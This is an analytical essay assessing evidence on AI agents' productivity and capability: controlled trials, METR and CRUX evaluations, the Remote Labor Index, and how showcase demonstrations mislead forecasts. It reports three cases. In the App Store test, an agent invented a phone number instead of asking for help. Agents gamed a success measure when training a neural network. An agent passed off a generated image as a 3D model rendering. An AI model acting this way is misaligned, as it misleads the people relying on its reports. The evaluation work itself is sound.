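Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small web game with either an agent or a deliberately limited chatbot. They gave the comparison group a chatbot partly because participants in other experiments had secretly used AI when it wasn't allowed. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code, which a measure of time per task would miss. The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, though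 a better agent might give its users even less reason to read the code.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial with people who had not yet adopted coding agents, so they had less reason to object to working without one. In March 2026, researchers randomly gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. After six months, these scientists had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

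Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. The two groups also differed less in their use of AI than the design suggests. For example, 42% of those given Claude Code used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering an agent, which may be much smaller than the effect of using one heavily.

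Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who chose to adopt agents. They produced more research than researchers who had not adopted them, but they may have been more productive to begin with, so that comparison alone could easily overstate the agents' effect.

### A company-wide measurement

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models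 from other companies.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. This estimate measures a whole company's progress, so it cannot show how much more any one engineer gets done, and it may not apply to less clearly defined work.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, which makes the assessment more credible than a company's own figure, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

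### Which way each method is likely to err

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding tools, but a typical study used only five. Averaging the results above would therefore be a mistake. The table instead gives the likely error in using each result as an estimate of value uplift.

| Method | Result | Likely error | Main reason |
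|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with tasks that developers choose | 4% to 18% less time | Too low | Missing tasks and people, work done in parallel |
| Survey question about speed | 3 times | Too high | Includes low-value tasks, relies on self-report |
| Survey questions about value | 1.4 to 2 times | Probably too high | Relies on self-report |
| Agent transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times | Too high | Leaves out work done without agents, includes low-value tasks |
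| Merged pull requests | 24% more | Unclear | Extra changes may be worth less, but the comparison group had other AI tools |
| Resolved issues at firms | At most 12% more | Possibly too low | Includes staff who barely used the agents |
| Fixed task with two models | 1.8 times | Unclear | One task, and no comparison with working unaided |

METR's trial probably understates the benefit on average, but its estimates are not a guaranteed minimum, because the intervals are wide enough that chance could have made them overstate the benefit instead. The people also differ from row to row, so the true figure for one group could lie outside the range that another group's results suggest.

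Estimates from transcripts tend to be too high, so low estimates are more informative than high ones. The METR employee with a factor of only 1.5 probably gained little from the agent overall. The colleague with a factor of 13 could have gained almost anything from a modest amount to a very large one.

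## April to December 2026: recording what the AI did and what people did

People arguing about whether someone had quietly repaired Cursor's browser by hand had little evidence except user names in the code history. A published record of the run could have settled the question. During 2026, a group of researchers proposed rules for keeping such records and tried them out, and OpenAI published a figure on how often its staff step in.

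### The CRUX rules

In April 2026, 17 researchers from universities, government, nonprofits and industry launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that regularly runs open-world evaluations. AI is more often tested with benchmarks, which are large sets of automatically graded tasks. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. A task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough for a company to train on, so a high score may exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. An agent can also fail a task because a website's check for human users blocked it, even though it could have done everything else.

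Nobody can clear such obstacles by hand across hundreds of tasks, but a person can do it for one long task. CRUX permits this because it wants to find the most that agents can do under good conditions, as an early warning of what may soon be common. It also means that readers cannot judge a success without knowing what people contributed. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. State which capability the test measures and what a success would imply.
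2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
3. Analyse the agent logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags odd behaviour.
5. Do trial runs first.
6. Report the cost.

They also want evaluators to specify what kinds of help they allow and how much. It is best to do this before the run, because an evaluator who decides afterwards can call any embarrassing failure an incidental obstacle. Some cases still need judgement even with rules. For example, proving that you are human is incidental when the task is to write an app, but it is part of the task when the test is whether agents can open accounts by themselves.

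### Ten earlier projects

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten projects from February 2025 to March 2026, including Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler. They concluded that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or a report of cost and results together. They did not score the projects rule by rule, but their summary allows a partial tally.

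| Project | People's role | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude playing a Pokémon video game | Setup only | Not disclosed |
| AI Village, where agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity | Setup only | About $50,000 a year |
| Project Vend, where Claude ran a small shop | Monitoring | Not disclosed |
| Cursor's browser | Setup only | $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Monitoring | About $20,000 |
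| Office tasks at Epoch AI | Setup only | $20 to $200 a month |
| OpenAI's design tool | Setup only | About $200 |
| Cloudflare's vinext | Collaboration | About $1,100 |
| Training a neural network to act as a computer | Mixed | $20 to $200 a month |
| Automated experiments on training a small language model | Collaboration | Under $100 |

Eight of the ten have a cost figure, but only five of the figures are reasonably specific. Two of the others are monthly subscription prices, and the one for Cursor's browser is a wide range.

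The labels for people's role are too coarse to show how much people helped the agents. Cursor's browser counts as "setup only", although Wilson Lin rewrote the agents' instructions between runs. The compiler counts as "monitoring", although Nicholas Carlini kept designing new tests as the agents made mistakes. The survey does not list which projects released their logs, the information an outsider would most need.

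The project labeled "mixed" shows how much human guidance can matter. Its researchers asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the success measure. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could do multi-step calculations that weren't in its training. Reporting only the guided run as something "AI did" would have hidden the most informative result, which was that both agents failed on their own.

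### An iPhone app

For its first test, CRUX had an agent publish a simple app in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether an agent could handle the bureaucracy, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple's staff. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, and gave the agent a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed.

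The agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times:

- They dealt with a two-factor sign-in, because Apple blocks software from clicking on such requests.
- They logged in to the Apple developer account when the agent prompted them.
- They restarted the scaffold after it crashed.
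- They gave the final approval to publish, as Apple's rules required.
- They told the agent to reuse sign-in details that it already had but could not find.

Kapoor and colleagues count only the last of these as the agent's failure, so they describe the run as having one avoidable intervention. They acknowledge that classing the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. A critic could fairly report five interventions and a supporter one, so the list is more useful than either number.

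The agent also made an error that nobody noticed in time to intervene. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, which the researchers discovered later in the logs. They had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking. An intervention count can therefore be low partly because the agent hid its difficulties, and only the logs would show this.

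The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to check every 5 minutes instead of the scaffold's usual 30. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being told to, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. This run could defensibly be described as "AI published an app for $25" or "AI published an app for $1,000". Neither figure includes the $50 in model use or the hours of human work that went into the setup.

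Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store page had a badly formatted screenshot. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test does not show how the agent would have handled a rejection. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

### Two research papers

The second test was much harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

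One question was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The original papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and extra money for computing.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. This surprised the project's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

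The record lists three interventions. The researchers patched a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a clearer rewrite because the first drafts were very hard to understand. The patch restarted a crashed session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. None of these interventions gave the agent a research idea, but the extension and the rewrite probably improved the papers. The papers failed even with this help, which makes the negative result more convincing.

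On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. The graders objected to poorly justified data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. One agent tried a few times to build a detector from the model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signals would work. Its grader called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

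*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), says the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. These show where the agents went wrong:

- The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.
- The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
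- The agents had AI reviewers grade their drafts. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but they responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team had co-written one of the original papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Those members would have had less reason to look for ways to make the agents succeed, though the team did extend the deadline and improve the scaffold after trial runs.

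A rerun of the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, produced many of the same failures. One difference was that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The sample is only two questions, however, and stronger models have since replaced both models tested. The team could not use Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

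The test also shows that two of CRUX's aims can conflict. Using an unpublished question keeps the agent from finding the answer online, but it also prevented the team from releasing detailed logs for the paper that was still private, so outsiders can check only the other run in full.

### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

Companies have far more agent logs than any outside project. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks set by its research staff, and to group the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It found that over the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI says agents still needed considerable steering, especially on complex tasks.

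The agents might have succeeded without those interventions. A researcher who is watching may correct a mistake that the agent would soon have found, or may change their mind about what they want. The figure is also consistent with nobody having intervened in up to just under half of the successes. Researchers choose what to give the agents, so none of this shows how agents would do on research tasks in general.

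OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could raise or lower the rate. If researchers started many of these tasks and never looked at them again, the tasks would have had few interventions, and leaving them out would make agents look more dependent on people than they are.

According to the report, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. Even if staff did nothing but watch agents one at a time, they could supervise only about 2.6 hours of each agent's eight-hour day (8/3.1).

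### Whole freelance jobs

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by testing agents on complete jobs and scoring only what they deliver. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects from the freelance market, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

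When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21%.

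This is much better evidence than a showcase, because the set of projects is fixed and every failure is counted. But the rise is not due to better models alone, because the Center for AI Safety also ran each model in a stronger scaffold for the July results. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

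The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950 (240 × 150/38), more than the average project was worth. The true cost was lower because the Center set the limit so that most projects would not reach it. Still, a client has to pay for the failed projects too, and has to find out which ones failed.

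The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for following trends.

One project shows what such a judge can miss. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover this, and a buyer who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done.

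### What a code history records

The agent does each project from start to finish, so the index does not need to establish who did the work. In ordinary software projects, people and agents change the same files, and the code history is often the only public evidence of who did what.

Most projects keep this history in a program called Git. Each commit has an author, a committer (whoever added it to the history), dates and a message. Git takes the names from the settings on the computer and does not verify them. If a developer pastes in code from a chatbot, Git records the developer as the only author. If an agent works under the developer's account, the history may look the same.

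By default, Claude Code adds its co-author label to the commit message, but users can turn this off. The label is the same whether the agent wrote the whole change or corrected one spelling mistake.

Git's "blame" feature also shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Suppose a person writes a 500-line file and an agent later adjusts the indentation of 400 lines. By default, Git attributes 80% of the file to the agent's commit, although the agent contributed none of the logic. Similarly, if a person runs a formatting tool on code that an agent wrote, Git attributes the reformatted lines to the person's commit.

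Many teams also combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, so the main history no longer shows the order of the agent's attempts and the person's corrections. Someone who rejected five designs and dictated the sixth can leave the same record as someone who accepted the first attempt without reading it.

A better record would link each commit to the agent log behind it, including the person's instructions. But publishing such records can expose secrets. In one of the CRUX research runs, the agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in the project's files. Someone has to remove such secrets before release, and outsiders then have to trust that nothing else was removed.

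### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

A computer can now determine whether a mathematical result is correct, but that doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

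The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

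The certificate would be the same if Alpöge had written every line by hand or if Claude had worked alone. A percentage of the original lines would be very weak evidence of who had the important ideas, because the proof can be made much shorter. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which was posted five days after the original and is less than half a percent as long.

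The evidence about credit is Alpöge's own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that the person mattered more at the start and the model more at the end, but it does not identify who thought of which step. The titles of the three articles also differ in whom they credit, with one naming only the mathematician, one putting Claude first and one putting Alpöge first.

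A full transcript would show which ideas Alpöge suggested and which Claude produced unprompted, but not whether Claude could have solved the problem without the suggestions. To test that, someone would have to give the same model the problem again without the suggestions or access to the published proof. Ruling out access to the proof gets harder with each new model trained on recent text.

### Evaluators inside the companies

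Companies keep most of their agent logs internal, so outsiders can't easily check figures such as OpenAI's intervention rate. Companies also kept tight control over outside evaluators in late 2025. METR, for example, disclosed in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the text.

Both leading American companies loosened their terms for independent evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

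OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

A company that can only redact a report has less control than one whose approval is needed to publish it, because it cannot suppress an unwelcome conclusion. But redaction can still remove the evidence for a conclusion, as it did when Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. A report that comes out a few months late may also describe a model that the company has already replaced.

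METR now has people inside both companies. If its agreement with OpenAI allows it, METR could read a random sample of agent logs at each company, count human interventions using the same definition, and publish comparable rates without revealing what either company was researching.

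## Looking back from December 2026: what a showcase should change in a forecast

Most people never read an agent log or an evaluator's report. They see one success, often in a video, and use it to guess what else the system can do and how soon it will be in ordinary use. Experiments have found patterns in how people make these guesses, and a short calculation shows how much one success should change someone's mind.

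### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

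For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses. They used these to train a program that predicts when a person will revise an estimate. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When mistakes mattered far more than right answers, they fitted GPT-4 worst, because people tended to trust it on questions it got wrong. In that second case, GPT-4 scored only slightly lower than the much weaker model Alpaca (0.379 against 0.392). All these models are now old.

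Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make such mistakes because they assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to human volunteers and to ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and did about as well on problems most people failed as on those nearly everyone solved.

Other participants, who did not know this, gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. Seeing it solve a problem that 87% of people fail raised their expectations by an estimated 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one that 7% fail, but the extra confidence was mistaken on these problems.

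Showcases nearly always feature something that people find hard, so this result suggests that viewers will infer too much from them. But the participants saw exam answers, not polished videos. The mistake would also be smaller for a model that does struggle more with tasks that people find hard.

Practice did not fully correct the assumption. In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like presentation, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box".

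The same habit can make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw equally unhelpful but stranger mistakes. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. So a clip of an absurd failure, like a clip of a brilliant success, can mislead viewers about a system.

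People also carry their impressions from one kind of task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed between tasks. People who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. A first impression from a showcase may therefore last well into a person's own use of the product.

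### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, describes the underlying error as confusing performance with competence. People see a system do something once and assume it has the wider ability they would expect of a person who did the same thing.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, gives the example of software that correctly labels a photo as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do this can also locate the baby in the picture and say where to hold a bottle to feed it. The software of the time could do neither, and it could have labeled a collage of baby parts as a baby.

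Computer vision has improved a great deal since then. In the talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) counted tracking people's whole bodies among the abilities ready for use in robots. This progress does not justify the inference from the 2015 label, because engineers had to develop the other abilities separately.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests why the inference works better for people. A student who gets a bad mark can notice the weakness and work harder, so a person's strengths and weaknesses tend to even out. The paper argues that AI models are poor at this kind of self-monitoring, so our intuitions about how their behaviour carries over between tasks are badly wrong. Answer.AI's testers ran into this problem with Devin.

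### One success and sixty attempts

Suppose a company shows an AI system completing a difficult task. The system is either capable and succeeds 90% of the time, or weak and succeeds 5% of the time. Before the demonstration, a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is capable. These numbers are invented.

If the company announced a single attempt in advance and it succeeded, the success is 18 times as likely from a capable system as from a weak one (90/5). By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 (20 to 80) by this ratio gives 18 to 4, which is an 82% probability that the system is capable.

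Now suppose the company made 60 attempts and showed only a successful one. A weak system fails all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so it had a 95% chance of producing something to show, while a capable system was practically certain to. The ratio of these probabilities is now only 1.05, so the viewer's belief that the system is capable should rise from 20% to 21%.

| Attempts behind the one success shown | Chance that a weak system produces at least one | Belief that the system is capable |
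|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 82% |
| 5 | 23% | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 28% |
| 60 | 95% | 21% |

The viewer usually doesn't know the number of attempts. If one attempt and sixty seem equally likely, the weak system's chance of producing a success is the average of 5% and 95%, or about 50%, and the capable system's is about 95%. Belief that the system is capable should then rise only to 32%. Even a moderate suspicion of hidden attempts removes most of the demonstration's value as evidence.

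The company can restore that value by publishing the results of all 60 attempts. If 54 succeeded, the system is almost certainly capable, and if only one did, it is almost certainly weak, though the company could have released the same video in either case.

People can make this kind of correction when they know exactly what is missing. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each of 186 students a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. Over ten rounds, a computer drew five balls at a time and showed the student every red ball but only about a tenth of the blue ones. The student guessed how many red balls the urn held.

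Students who knew this rule chose the highest number 31% of the time, close to the correct rate of one third. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden chose it 53% of the time, and those who didn't know that any were hidden chose it 57% of the time. Students who didn't know the rule were just as confident as those who did. Enke also found, in *What You See Is All There Is*, that a substantial fraction of participants used only the information in front of them.

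Guessing the contents of an urn is much simpler than judging an AI product. Still, the result suggests that a general warning such as "results may vary" will help viewers little, and that stating the number of attempts ("we tried this 60 times") could help them a lot.

### A real case with the failures counted

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and in January 2026 people began using GPT-5.2 Pro to solve some of them. News of the successes spread quickly online. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that failures rarely appear in public, and a new database of attempts showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%.

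*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test designed to avoid this problem. The researchers chose 68 open problems in advance, allowed $300 per attempt and had every solution formally checked. The success rate was 3%, which implies about $10,000 per solution. They call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and quote Tao's complaint that most earlier evidence did not come from controlled conditions.

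A denominator can also mislead. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in a study of 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open ones by itself, or 0.6%. Another figure from the work, 13 out of 700, looks like a success rate three times as high. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include answers the AI found in existing literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

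The successes matter even at low rates like these. One correct new proof shows that an AI system can find one, however many other attempts fail. An internal OpenAI model, for example, has disproved Erdős's well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The number of attempts matters for predicting what the next one will produce and what it will cost.

A 5% success rate can be very useful when results are easy to check, as formal proofs are, but is much less useful when a person has to inspect twenty plausible programs to find the one that works.

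### Adding undisclosed help

Hidden help weakens a showcase for the same reason as hidden attempts, because it makes a weak system more likely to succeed. Let h be the probability that someone secretly helped, and suppose that with help either system succeeds 95% of the time. On a single attempt, the weak system's chance of success is

(1 − h) × 5% + h × 95%

With h at 10%, this is 14%, and the viewer's belief should rise from 20% to 62% instead of 82%. With h at 30%, it should rise to 42%. If someone certainly helped, the viewer learns nothing from the success about which system it is, and belief should stay at 20%. The investor who tried Nate's shopping app while engineers stood by to complete test purchases was in roughly this position.

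These figures assume that help is equally likely for both systems. The makers of a weak system have more reason to help it, so belief should usually rise by less than these figures indicate.

A demonstration that relied on human help can still be useful evidence. Brooks observes that most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the loop, often the user, whose intelligence "smooths the edges". Such a demonstration is a fair guide for customers who will have the same kind of help, but a poor one for buyers who hope to do without it.

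### How long the real abilities took

Some of the abilities in exaggerated showcases later became real. The length of the delay depends heavily on what counts as the same ability.

Google released its staged conversation with Gemini in December 2023. In May 2024, OpenAI showed GPT-4o holding a spoken conversation and responding to the view from a phone's camera on a live stream. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering live video conversations to paying ChatGPT customers, so outsiders could try the feature on their own objects and games. The delay was five months to a live demonstration and a year by the stricter test of public availability.

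The gap for Tesla's October 2016 video is negative if the equivalent is a single successful drive with a person on board. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls riding in a Google prototype onto a highway and safely back in 2012, four years before the video. But Tesla's caption said the driver was there only for legal reasons, so a better equivalent is the service that Waymo, Google's sister company, opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, with nobody in the driver's seat. That service came four years after the video, covered a limited area and used more sensors than Tesla did.

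Tesla's own closest equivalent came in June 2025, when it released a video of a Model Y driving from its Texas factory to a buyer's home with nobody inside. This was again a single trip chosen by the company. There appears to be no well-documented case of the cars Tesla was selling in 2016 driving their owners around without supervision. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, names the rate of human intervention as the key measure for self-driving cars, and that rate cannot be estimated from one chosen trip.

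Devin's freelance job dates from March 2024. The first good evidence of agents doing such jobs to a professional standard came 19 months later, in the first Remote Labor Index results of October 2025, although the index involves no live clients. Cognition's description encouraged people to imagine an agent finding an ordinary job on Upwork, completing it alone and collecting the payment. No well-documented case of this appears to exist.

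| Showcase | Closest real equivalent | Delay | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini video | GPT-4o's live demonstration | 5 months | OpenAI chose the tasks |
| Gemini video | Live video in ChatGPT | 12 months | No published failure rate |
| Tesla video | Waymo's driverless service | 4 years | Different car, limited area |
| Tesla video | Tesla's factory delivery | 8 years 8 months | One trip that Tesla chose |
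| Devin's job | First Remote Labor Index results | 19 months | No live client or payment |

### Showcases as early warnings

Dismissing showcases would have produced some bad forecasts. A viewer who concluded in December 2023 that live conversation about video was unrealistic would have been wrong within months. Someone who read about Devin's failures at Answer.AI and concluded that agents could not do freelance work would have been surprised by the Remote Labor Index results of November 2026. Amodei's 90% prediction may also have come true at Anthropic, about eight months late.

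Staged demonstrations often exaggerate the speed or reliability of an ability the system does have. Gemini did interpret the pictures, and Tesla's prototype could sometimes drive the route. Engineering can improve both speed and reliability. For someone preparing for misuse or job losses, hearing about an ability a year late may do much more harm than hearing about it a year early, so weak evidence can justify some preparation.

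At the pace of improvement seen on the Remote Labor Index, a system that succeeds once in twenty attempts would reach a 90% success rate in about 20 months. This rough estimate uses odds, which are successes divided by failures. The best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so the odds doubled about every 2.7 months. Going from a 5% success rate to 90% raises the odds from 1/19 to 9, a factor of 171, which is about 7.4 doublings.

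This pace may not last, and better models account for only part of it. Physical machines have improved far more slowly. Brooks's rule of thumb is that robots need at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each additional nine. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the odds double about every three years. Brooks does not claim that this pace holds at lower success rates, but if it did, going from 5% to 90% would take 22 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast the field is moving, and a showcase provides almost no information about that.

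### Why later success does not vindicate the claim

Sceptics can accept all the dates above and still deny that the showcases were good evidence. The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it was to appear if the claim was true than if it was false. Tesla had enough attempts in October 2016 to film a clean run even with a very unreliable car, so the video should have changed viewers' minds very little. Waymo's success four years later does not make the video better evidence, and anyone who bought a Tesla in 2016 because of it did not get a car that could drive itself.

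It is also unclear how much a showcase adds to what forecasters already know. By the autumn of 2023, ChatGPT could accept pictures and spoken questions. A forecaster who had noticed this could have expected live conversation about video within a year or two without seeing Google's film. To credit the film, someone would have to show that people who relied on it made better predictions than people who followed the general trend.

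Even specialists can misjudge the present when they rely on general impressions. The experts who wrongly predicted a large speedup in METR's first trial may have been right about where the technology was heading, but that would have been little help to a manager setting deadlines that spring.

Brooks makes the strongest case for patience, because the early demonstrations in his example were real. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. In 2012, the Google prototype took him out and back safely. In August 2026 he rode in a Waymo in San Francisco, where he says the company has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles, still a tiny share of the city's cars. The car left him somewhere other than his house, even after he spent over 20 minutes with customer support. Someone who took the early demonstrations to mean that driverless cars would soon be everywhere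 was wrong by decades.

Brooks argues that software also spreads slowly, typically over 20 years or more. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, he replied that people always believe their own time is different. His examples are good evidence about how long a technology takes to spread through the economy. How soon an ability first works is a separate question, and his record on it is weaker. In 2015 he wrote that people were grossly overestimating what machines would be able to do over the next few decades, and eleven years later AI systems are solving open problems in mathematics.

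We can't tell from the three delays how reliable showcases are as warnings, because the cases are not a random sample. They are famous, and people kept returning to them partly because the technology kept improving. Brooks also chose his opposite examples, such as the Hyperloop train companies that have all shut down, to support his argument.

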